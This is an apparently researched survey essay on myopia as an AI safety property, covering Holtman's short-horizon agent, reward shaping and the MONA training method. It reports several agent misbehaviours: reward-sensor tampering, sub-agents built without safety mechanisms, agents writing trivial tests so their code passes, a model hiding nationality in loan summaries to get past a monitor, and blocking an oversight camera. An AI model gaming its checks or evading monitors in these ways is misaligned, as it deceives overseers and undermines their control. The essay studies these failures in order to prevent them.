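Predictions can also be dangerous. If a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A system that maximizes only its current score could choose such a prediction because it is easy to get right. In response to *Defining Myopia*, Hubinger therefore proposed that the agent's goal should concern only its output, not the output's effects. Demski worried that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output on its expected effects. Hubinger clarified that he meant goals that do not depend on those effects at all, such as matching what a particular person would write.

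Such an agent could still be useful for long projects. Hubinger's example is an agent that tries to produce the action closest to what an idealized group of people would choose after consulting one another at length. The people can plan years ahead, while the agent cares only about how well its current output matches theirs. Critics object that this moves the dangerous long-range planning into the process the agent imitates, and that a good enough imitation of a deceptive process will also deceive. Defenders accept this but say designers should choose a process that would not deceive anyone. Myopia would then only need to stop the agent from adding deception of its own.

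## Holtman's short-horizon agent: a full world model with limited planning

Designers who write an agent's planner themselves can set its horizon directly, whereas training an agent on near-term rewards may not make it myopic. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) specifies an agent with such a planner, intended for hypothetical systems that match or exceed human problem-solving. The agent acts and learns indefinitely, but it chooses each action as if the world ended after N steps.

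### The learning world and the planning world

Holtman describes an agent with two diagrams. The learning world is where the agent really acts. The agent records every transition it observes there, and a learning system turns this record into a one-step world model, L. The planning world is a simulation inside the agent. It starts in the current state, changes according to L, and contains the reward function. The agent finds the best policy for the planning world, takes that policy's first action in the learning world, and then builds a new planning world from the updated record.

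An ordinary agent's planning world has no end. The planning world of Holtman's short time horizon agent, or STH agent, stops after N steps. If o is the record, s is the current state and N = 5, the definition amounts to

π(o, s) = π\*(s), where π\* maximizes E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + γ⁴R₄]

Here π is the agent's policy in the learning world, π\* is the best policy in the planning world, and E is the average over the outcomes that L predicts. This is model predictive control with no terminal cost. Holtman calls the approach counterfactual planning because designers deliberately make the planning world differ from the real one, which does not end after N steps.

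The definition puts no limit on the world model L. Holtman calls a learning system "reasonable" if L eventually comes close enough to the true transition probabilities, which designers might check with a benchmark. This standard involves neither rewards nor N. Designers can therefore keep improving L, and could run it for a thousand steps for their own forecasts, without changing how far ahead the agent plans.

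### Why Holtman wants the limit

Holtman gives three reasons why this kind of myopia could be useful for safety.

1. The agent will never start a plan that invests in new capabilities which pay off only after more than N steps. Its actions are therefore easier for overseers to interpret.
2. Designers can more easily write a reward function that is safe enough, because mistakes about events that can happen only in the far future have no immediate effect on safety.
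3. If the agent and people ever came to an all-out fight, its human opponents could exploit its short-sightedness.

With N = 5, the STH agent picks option A (1 point now) over option B (10 points after 20 steps), as the earlier five-step planner with no terminal value did. Years of further learning would not change this choice. The third reason works the same way, since the agent will not give up any reward now to block a countermove that would first affect its reward at step 6.

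Even an agent intelligent enough to notice the limit has no direct incentive to remove it. A longer horizon would help the agent collect rewards after step N, but the planning world contains no such rewards. Holtman uses similar reasoning to reject an argument about an agent with a stop button, noting that only the agent in the planning world is maximizing the reward function. The agent could still damage the limit by accident or while pursuing something else. Holtman warns that an agent might dismantle parts of its own computer because they are in its way.

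### Three ways to make the agent choose B

The STH agent ignores B only if nothing else in its design gives it information about later rewards. It can get this information in at least three ways without simulating more than five steps.

| Design, with N = 5 and γ = 0.95 | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original STH agent | 1 | 0 | A |
| With a correct terminal value | 1 | 3.6 | B |
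| With a reward for progress | −2.6 | 0 | B |
| With a model that predicts discounted future outcomes | 1 | 3.6 | B |

A terminal value changes Holtman's planning world by adding something after its last step. Designers can reward progress without such a change, because Holtman's definition allows any reward function.

### Rewards for progress

Rewards for progress can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 on reaching a goal. Suppose its designers add 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal but not punished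 for driving away, rode in circles around its starting point.

The paper that the slides explain, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), gives a way to avoid this. Designers assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. The bicycle then loses on the way back whatever bonus it gained on the way out. Over N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

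[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential between the first and the last cancels. The starting state is the same for every plan, so Φ(s₀) does not affect which plan wins. If the agent plans over an infinite horizon and the potentials are bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. The bonuses then leave the ranking of plans unchanged, so a far-sighted agent has the same best policy as before.

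With a finite N, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats it as an unwanted bias, but a planner that used Φ as its terminal value would add the same term. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) proves that, for any finite search depth, shaping the reward with Φ and using Φ as the terminal value give every plan the same score, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. The first two repairs in the table are therefore equivalent, although only one appears to extend the horizon.

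Now let Φ be the optimal value function V\*, which gives the discounted reward the best policy would collect from each state. A planner that looks a single step ahead scores an action by

r + γV\*(s') − V\*(s)

The first two terms are the action's reward plus the best that can follow it, which is the action's full long-run value. The last term is the value of the best action available. The score is therefore 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other, and a one-step planner with this reward acts optimally over the whole future. (If outcomes are random, the same holds for the average score.)

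In the running example, the starting state has a value of 3.58. Choosing A gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 0, so A scores 1 − 3.58 = −2.58. Choosing B gives no reward but leads to a state with value 3.77, or 3.58 after discounting, so B scores 0. An agent with an unlimited horizon would lose the difference, 2.58, by choosing A. An STH agent with N = 1 would therefore choose B, even though its planning world ends after one step.

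However, someone has to know V\* first, and Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* that knowing it makes the learning problem trivial. They tested a potential halfway between V\* and the value of the best next action if all later actions were random. Averaged over 500 runs on a 5×5 grid, a standard learning algorithm reached the best policy faster with the shaped reward than with the original. But they computed the potential from full knowledge of the grid, so the test does not show that an agent could find such a reward with little computation.

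Rewards can also influence a short-sighted planner in ways that a terminal value cannot. Suppose two routes start and end in the same places and take equally long, but one crosses a flower bed. A terminal value adds the same amount to both because it depends only on where a plan ends, while a general reward function can penalize crossing the flower bed. Sorg and colleagues show that reward design is therefore strictly more flexible than adding a terminal value. They argue that this flexibility helps when a planner samples only some of the possible futures and so makes errors before the end of its search.

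### Learning a reward for a short-sighted agent

In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) had a program learn such a reward. Their agents maximize a discounted total, but the aim is a high undiscounted total over a whole episode. In one example, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, but only half a point per step in a puddle on the way. The best possible total is −6.5. With a discount factor below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and ends up with −11. With a suitably modified reward, even an agent with a discount factor of zero heads for the goal.

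Tessler and Mannor's method learns the new reward by comparing pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour, each up to 100 steps long. It adjusts the reward until the stretch with the higher real total also has the higher discounted total under the new reward. The agent learns at the same time as the reward is being adjusted, and receives only the new reward. They tested this on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The table shows the average real total over five training runs.

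| Discount factor | Effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Original reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.985 | 67 steps | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.98 | 50 steps | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.97 | 33 steps | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 523 | 970 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 414 | 801 |

At γ = 0.98, the learned reward recovered most of the performance lost by shortening the horizon from 100 steps to 50. At 0.95 and below, scores remained poor. Results varied widely between runs at short horizons, with a standard deviation of 730 at γ = 0.97 and 510 at γ = 0.9. The method did not help at γ = 1, where the underlying algorithm was unstable.

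The agents in the lower rows did not look as far ahead as the process that produced their reward, which compared totals over as many as 100 steps. The experiment is also not a direct test of an STH agent, because discounting never cuts off the future completely.

Tessler and Mannor prove that for any discount factor γ above zero, some reward function ranks all courses of action in the order of their real totals. This fails at zero. Suppose an agent can leave a building by an exit worth 1, or go through a gate and then choose between a prize worth 2 and a trap worth −1. With γ = 0, only the reward for reaching the gate counts at the start, so the routes to the prize and the trap must have the same score. The agent can still act optimally if reaching the gate earns 1.5, because it goes through the gate and then prefers the prize.

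### A model that predicts the discounted future

The third repair changes the world model. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) introduced the γ-model (gamma-model), which predicts the state at a random future step instead of always predicting the next state. To choose that step, a count starts at the agent's action and has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step, so later steps are discounted by being less likely to be chosen. At γ = 0 the model always predicts the next state, so it is an ordinary one-step model. At γ = 0.95 it predicts 20 steps ahead on average.

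The model can learn this from single recorded steps. With probability 1 − γ, the training target is the next state the agent observed. Otherwise, it is a state the model predicts from that next state. Information about distant states thus spreads backwards through the model's predictions, as reward does in temporal-difference learning.

The chance that the clock stops in a given state is proportional to the discounted time the agent will spend there, so a single prediction is enough to estimate an action's value. If rewards depend on the state, the value in the running example is

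r₀ + γ/(1 − γ) × (average reward in the predicted states)

After the agent chooses B, the clock has a 1.9% chance of stopping exactly when the reward of 10 arrives. The average reward is therefore 0.19, and multiplying it by 0.95/0.05 = 19 gives 3.6. An agent that makes one such prediction for each option picks B without simulating any of the steps in between.

At γ = 0.99, a one-step model would need a 299-step rollout to cover 95% of the discounted future. The γ-model avoids the compounding error of that rollout, but Janner and colleagues point out that errors can instead build up during training, when the model learns from its own predictions. Like a value function, a γ-model depends on a particular policy for all later actions. Unlike a value function, it does not depend on the reward, so designers can reuse it for a new task.

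In control experiments, Janner and colleagues used a γ-model with γ = 0.8, which predicts five steps ahead on average, and added a learned terminal value with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent learned about twice as fast as SAC, a model-free algorithm, and eventually performed as well. At these settings the terminal value has a weight of 95%, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a γ-model could supply long-range foresight by itself.

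Holtman's definition rules out this repair because it requires L to approximate what happens in one step. But this requirement could be difficult to check. Holtman allows planning worlds that are "almost a black box", and designers might not be able to tell how much time a predicted step covers in such a model.

### What the limit leaves open

A limit of N steps does not remove the incentive for harmful actions that earn reward within N steps. Holtman describes an agent whose reward is the number of paperclips reported by a sensor. It could alter the sensor, or its own computer, to register an enormous number, and the reward would be so large that tampering would be worth attempting even with a 1% chance of success. If the tampering takes three steps, an STH agent with N = 5 has the same incentive. Holtman suggests capping the reward and penalizing any intrusion near the sensor or computer.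 He also intends his safety mechanisms to be combined, so an STH agent could have a stop button, a terminal through which people correct its reward function, and an automatic shutdown if it expects to achieve too much.

The agent also makes no effort to avoid later harm. Suppose option C gives a reward of 1.1 now but causes a disaster after 20 steps, to which the reward function correctly assigns −1,000. The STH agent prefers C to A. Holtman's second reason is that mistakes in the reward function about the distant future do no immediate damage, but the short planning horizon also makes the agent ignore correct rewards for that future.

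The protection also depends on how long a step lasts. Five steps take half a second for a controller that acts ten times a second, and a working week for an agent whose actions each take a day. If designers gave the agent skills lasting ten steps each and counted each skill as one step, N = 5 would cover 50 of the original steps and the agent would choose B. In a comment on *Graphical world models, counterfactuals and machine learning*, Holtman accepts that one cannot reliably build an STH agent around a system that cannot learn how long its actions take. He expects these durations to be fairly easy to learn if the agent's observations carry time stamps. *The looming shadow of deception* raises a different difficulty, that nobody knows how to estimate the right time limit.

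A series of short plans can also add up to a long project. Suppose an agent runs a factory with 3 machines, each of which makes one paperclip per step. It can trade 3 paperclips for another machine, which starts work on the next step, and its reward is the number of paperclips left over. With N = 5 and γ = 0.95, a machine bought now makes four paperclips within the plan, with a discounted value of 3.52, which is more than the 3 paperclips traded for it. A machine bought one step later would make only three within the plan, worth 2.71 at the time of purchase, so every plan is to buy machines now and none later. But the agent replans at each step, and each time it buys as many machines as it can. After 22 steps it has more than 1,000 machines and has kept almost no paperclips.

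This is consistent with Holtman's first reason, since every purchase pays for itself within five steps, and at a price of 4 paperclips the agent would never buy a machine. But it weakens the benefit for oversight, because an overseer who read any one of these plans would see a single round of purchases and no sign of continuing growth. The planning world is wrong about the agent's own later behaviour, and better learning would not correct this, because Holtman's agents do not use a model of their own policy when they plan.

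One of the machines could be another AI system. Holtman points out that an agent might build a more capable sub-agent and would be unlikely to copy its own safety mechanisms into it, since they would not increase the agent's reward. He says the general problem of stopping such sub-agents in an emergency is unsolved. An STH agent would build a sub-agent if doing so increased its own reward within N steps, and it would have no reason to limit the sub-agent's horizon to N.

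## MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Unlike Holtman's agent, a language model has no separate planner with a step count to set, so designers have to limit its foresight through training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) as a way to do this while still letting the agent learn long tasks. Training reinforces each action only for the reward that immediately follows it, but this reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

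### Where the foresight comes from

Suppose an agent takes action a₀ in state s₀. The table shows what each method trains the agent to maximize when it chooses a₀.

| Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|
| r₀ + average of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …) | r₀ + approval(s₀, a₀) |

Ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates an action a₀ by its immediate reward plus later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much a₀ improves the agent's prospects. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent complete whole episodes, split each one into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run a standard training update.

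In the running example, an ordinary agent that tries option B receives 10 points after 20 steps, and training eventually credits the original choice with 3.6 points. Under MONA, those 10 points reinforce only the last action before they arrive. The agent learns to choose B over A only if B's approval is more than 1 point higher than A's, for example when the supervisor gives B 2 points and A none.

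In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call these two routes "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". They prefer the second because it rewards only strategies that make sense to the overseer. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a research project, and the agent can explain its action before the overseer judges it. But the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

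### Setting up a reward hack

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it. In a multi-step reward hack, at least two of the steps are necessary for the high reward.

In one of the paper's experiments, an agent writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 0.1 for correct tests and up to 1 for the share of its tests that the program passes. Suppose it can write varied tests, 70% of which its program would pass, or trivial tests, which any program would pass. Both sets are correct, so both earn 0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the varied tests with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the trivial ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so it teaches the agent to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier.

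Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but MONA does not require anyone to notice it. In this example, the overseer never checks whether the tests are trivial.

Farquhar and colleagues express the argument with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something that training maximizes. Such paths run through every later state and reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, but end at the immediate reward and the approval in MONA.

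The agent therefore still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. It can also exploit an opportunity that arises by accident, because MONA removes only the incentive to create one. If a MONA agent happens to write trivial tests, for example, it earns the most reward in its next step by exploiting them.

### Three experiments

The test-writing experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 training problems. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Both training methods used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each method ten times.

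The ordinary agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did badly on high-quality held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's programs did much better on the held-out tests. Since nothing in the first reward favoured varied tests, MONA probably preserved the model's existing tendency to write them.

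In the loan experiment, the agent first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized references to nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

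MONA reached roughly 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a much higher value, although its penalties from the monitor were also close to zero. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality in its summaries without stating it. The penalty was probably not why it avoided stating nationality, because the results were similar in a run that accidentally rewarded such mentions. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

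The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, at which point a camera detects the box and ends the episode. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both. Each box earns 1 point and each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so a second box offsets 100 steps. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the hack increases the total reward whenever there is time for it.

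Here the researchers could vary the number of steps over which training counts rewards. They took the approval from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. With a one-step horizon, the agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. Adding random noise to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, some longer horizon gave good performance without hacking. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task.

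The safe horizon also depends on how long the hack takes. In a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could have a longer horizon before it began to hack. Designers usually won't know how long the shortest hack is, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate.

MONA might have worked only because approval steered the agent away from ever trying the hack. The MONA paper tested this by starting training from a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch, so MONA must also have changed what training reinforced.

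### What MONA costs

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent because it does not maximize the total. This was desirable in the loan experiment, where the ordinary agent earned the extra reward by using nationality. It would be a drawback if the extra reward came from good plans that the overseer failed to appreciate.

A MONA agent still acts optimally if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, for the same reason that a one-step planner with an exact terminal value does.

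Approval from an imperfect expert can also produce an agent better than the expert. Suppose a driver normally takes a route worth 5 points, but can tell that a different first turn, followed by their usual driving, would be worth 6. An agent that imitates the driver gets 5, while a MONA agent whose approval comes from the driver's estimates takes the better turn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every state if the approval for each action exactly equals the value of taking it and then following the expert's policy.

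A longer training horizon does not always bring more reward. The MONA paper constructs a small problem in which an agent with a one-step horizon gets a reward of 91 and one with a two-step horizon gets −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a large loss on the third.

### Approval compared with a learned terminal value

When MONA counts rewards over n steps instead of one, its objective is roughly

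r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + approval at the end

This has the same form as a plan's score with a terminal value, but the last term is approval, which depends on what the overseer expects to be useful. The critics in TD-MPC2 and Dreamer instead learn from later rewards, so they assign high values to whatever the reward function rewards.

In Camera Dropbox, a critic trained on episodes with the hack would learn to assign a blocked camera a value of nearly 2, because the agent usually pushes in two boxes afterward. The overseer's approval is based on a policy that pushes in one box, so the same state gets a value of less than 1. A planner using the critic would therefore block the camera and one using the approval would not, even if both searched equally far ahead.

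The overseer's approval and a learned value can give nearly the same scores if the reward function is correct and the overseer is competent. Approval is safer when the reward function rewards something harmful, but a learned value is better when the reward function is correct and the overseer misses a good plan. A neural network can supply either score, depending on whether it learns from the overseer's judgements or from the rewards that followed.

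Counting rewards from more than one step also makes the incentives harder to analyse. With a two-step horizon, rewards at the third step influence how the agent learns to act at the second, and that behaviour affects how much reward is credited to the first action. A reward can therefore influence actions outside the two-step window. Farquhar and colleagues call this effect hard to predict, but they expect it to be more benign than optimizing for the distant reward directly.

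### Approval based on outcomes

If the reward function is flawed, an accurate prediction of future reward includes the reward from hacks, so making approval predict results more accurately does not necessarily improve it. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis for approval | Hacks it could still reward |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | Very few, but many good plans also go unrewarded |
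| The overseer's prediction of how useful the action is | Those whose steps look useful to the overseer |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Those that the predictor foresees and the overseer does not understand |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Those that the overseer might complete unknowingly |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Those that work in the simulator |
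| The result when the agent finishes the task in reality | All of those that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary conveys nationality. They would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was good. The blog post lists prediction markets as an acceptable source of approval. When a commenter raised this problem, the reply conceded that individual humans would then no longer understand the strategy.

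The researchers tested something close to the fourth method in the loan task. A frozen language model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training still gave the agent no credit for its own later actions, but the hack returned. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality without being given it. A myopic agent can therefore set up a hack for another decision-maker to complete if the approval depends on the result.

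Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, set out to measure how safety changes with the type of approval. Heath repackaged the public code and confirmed the original contrast from the MONA team's released results, without repeating the training runs. The new experiments replaced the exact approval with noisy, deliberately wrong or learned versions. The learned approval was the predicted probability of the intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of the hack, each estimated by a separate simple classifier.

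| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released results) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released results) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval (Heath's run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The hack did not return with any of the learned approvals, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training could make the agent more capable, bring back the hack, or both.

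These experiments also do not test the main warning about outcomes, because Heath did not try approval based on finishing the task in a simulator. A classifier that predicts hacking needs examples labelled as hacks. Labelling them is easy on a small grid, but MONA is meant for situations where the overseer cannot recognize hacks.

### Ngo's objection

In his 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, Richard Ngo argued that approval good enough to train a capable agent would recreate the incentives that myopic training is supposed to remove. He begins with an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be any approval function, and define a reward

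R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in the next state)

An agent that maximizes its total discounted R has the same best policy as one that maximizes M at each step. Suppose the approval is 1 for A, 3.58 for B, and 3.77 for continuing with B one step later. The formula gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 3.58 − 0.95 × 3.77, which is 0 after rounding. The reward stays at 0 until the payment arrives, when it is 10, so the formula recovers the original rewards. Under either training method, an agent does well if it works out that B leads to the payment, so both methods can favour an agent that makes long-term plans.

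This is consistent with MONA's results because the equivalence requires a different reward function for each training method, whereas the test-writing and loan experiments gave both methods the same rewards. With those imperfect rewards, only the ordinary agent had an incentive to set up a later gain.

Ngo's second argument is that a supervisor has to predict where a step will lead before approving it. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed, the propaganda in it might persuade the supervisor to approve. A vaguer prediction would be safer but could not support plans that depend on details. For instance, someone supervising the building of a rocket may need to know months in advance which bolts it requires.

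Defenders of myopic training reply that small mistakes are less dangerous in approval than in a reward function. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of circling. Ngo answers that a person who can spot bad behaviour could penalize it just as well through the reward. The disagreement is partly about whether people are better at judging actions or outcomes.

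Another reply is that the overseer can be more capable than the agent. A group of people with AI assistants might take hours to judge an action that the agent chose in a second. Such an overseer could predict the agent's plans well and would be harder to manipulate. This works only while oversight keeps up with the agent's capabilities, and it makes training more expensive.

A supervisor could also wait until the end of an episode before approving each action. This makes the judgements better informed, but if the whole sequence misleads the supervisor, they will approve every action in it. The loan experiment with the frozen model supports Ngo on this point. The main experiments are more favourable to MONA, since fairly crude approval produced useful agents even though it didn't track long-run value closely. But the two language-model tasks had only two steps, and the model could already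 do much of the work, so they are weak evidence on whether crude approval is enough for a difficult project lasting months.

Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a MONA agent might still reason about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them, a concern they trace largely to discussions such as Ngo's. MONA gives the agent no incentive to do this but cannot rule it out.

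### When the overseer cannot recognize good steps

MONA is most useful when good actions are easier to recognize than to invent. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year but does not know how. An AI that cares only about immediate reward proposes one step at a time. If the person can reliably tell which steps are good, the AI's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the money. Together, the steps form a long, superhuman plan, although the AI has no long-term goal.

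The overseer can sometimes be wrong. In the comments on the blog post, Shah considers an agent that books a restaurant table. The overseer might wrongly approve a click on the menu, but can then approve going back and clicking on the booking link. The agent might be inefficient but would still complete the booking. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which should prevent many simple mistakes.

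Persistent mistakes by the overseer are more serious. If the overseer sees no value in option B, a MONA agent will keep choosing A however often it has seen B yield a reward of 10, whereas an ordinary agent would learn from that reward. If the overseer approves of steps that merely sound impressive, training will produce more of them. Carlsmith notes that such a failure leads to plans that look good but do not work, rather than plans optimized for an AI takeover. The failure is therefore less dangerous, but the agent is still useless for the task.

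Designers can try to make each step easier to judge by making it smaller. Small steps also limit the damage that one action can do, which matters because MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step. In the test-writing task, for example, the agent could have written a program that listed the expected answer to every test. However, the usefulness of a very small step can depend heavily on what the agent does next, so the overseer may have to predict more of the plan.

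Some good steps will look bad to the overseer, whatever their size. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players initially took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move, because a human overseer would not have approved it. Giving up such moves in Go would have no benefit, since the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be wrong, MONA gives up both brilliant discoveries and hacks, because an overseer who cannot understand a high-scoring plan cannot reliably tell which it is.

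## Language models: trained on the next token, used for long tasks

The language models in the MONA experiments could already write programs and summarize loan applications before reinforcement learning began. Most of that ability came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss on the next token also rewards some preparation for later tokens, and developers now usually go on to train their models on whole tasks. Language models may therefore be less myopic than the apparent one-step horizon of their pretraining suggests.

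### What next-token training rewards

Most language models are transformers, which perform a separate computation at each position in the text. Each computation produces internal activations, known as hidden states, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. Computations at later positions can read the hidden states from earlier ones. For a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the loss adds up the errors at all positions:

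loss = −ln p(x₂ | x₁) − ln p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − … − ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the computation at position 50 reads a hidden state from position 10, training to reduce the error at position 50 also adjusts the computation at position 10. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concludes that training optimizes accuracy over the whole sequence, so a model with limited capacity will predict the next token less accurately if this improves later predictions enough. For example, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" immediately starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next token is almost certainly "is".

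Pretraining does not reward a model for changing what comes later. After the model predicts token 10, it is given the real token 10 regardless of its prediction, so the prediction cannot make later tokens easier to predict. The post calls a model "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own output.

A commenter on the post imagines a model that must predict the 10th Fibonacci number, 55, and then the 11th, 89, which is the sum of 55 and the 9th number, 34. The model could write 55.0000000000034 to keep the 34 for its next prediction. Training would remove this habit, because the extra digits make the first prediction worse and the model receives the true 55, without them, before it makes the next one. Pretraining therefore doesn't reward the behavior that the safety argument for myopia is about, in which an agent does worse now to bring about something better later.

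This reasoning weakens when the training text includes the output of language models, since the text then depends partly on how such models behave. A consequence-blind model can also write deceptive or power-seeking text if it is predicting an author who would write it. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) discusses giving pretrained models the test that Krueger and colleagues designed. A learner fails this test by giving up reward now to benefit its future self, which could happen even with a discount factor of zero. A language model might fail only because it imitates far-sighted people, so a failure would be more worrying if imitation did not explain it.

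### How much models prepare for later tokens

A hidden state that helps with later tokens does not prove that the model prepared for them, because whatever helps predict the current token may also be useful later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this "breadcrumbs", and use "pre-caching" for computing something only because it will be useful later. To separate the two, they trained transformers while blocking gradients from later errors to earlier positions. The resulting model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training has not shaped them for later use.

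One experiment used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. The model received a random number at each position and usually had to repeat it, but occasionally had to output a sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine when its number arrives is much easier than computing ten at once. When only 1% of positions required the sum, there was a 90% chance that a given sine would never be needed, yet the ordinary model computed the sines in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the model with the blocked adjustments and 1.26 for always answering zero.

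Preparation mattered much less on ordinary text. The table shows the average loss per token for models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Later errors cannot adjust earlier computation | 3.40 |
| The same, but reading the hidden states of a frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Reads no earlier hidden states | 5.33 |

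Access to earlier hidden states lowered the loss by 2.05, and about 94% of that benefit remained when the model had no training signal to prepare for later tokens. The third row indicates how much worse the ordinary model predicts the next token because it also prepares for later ones. The effect is small, since a model whose preparation was done by another network had a loss only 0.02 lower.

Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments with a similar pattern, in which blocking these adjustments reduced performance only slightly at 117 million parameters and more as models grew to 1.5 billion. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and Wu and colleagues trained theirs on sequences of only 64 tokens. The results therefore don't indicate how far ahead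 current models prepare.

### Planned rhymes and short-range reasoning

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) provides more direct evidence of planning. It traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features representing "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word.

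These interventions show that the planned word influenced the words before it, which a probe that only predicts future tokens could not show. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. Next-token training alone could have produced this planning, because a model can predict a poet's next word more easily if it has worked out how the line will end. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received further training, so the experiment cannot show which stage produced the planning.

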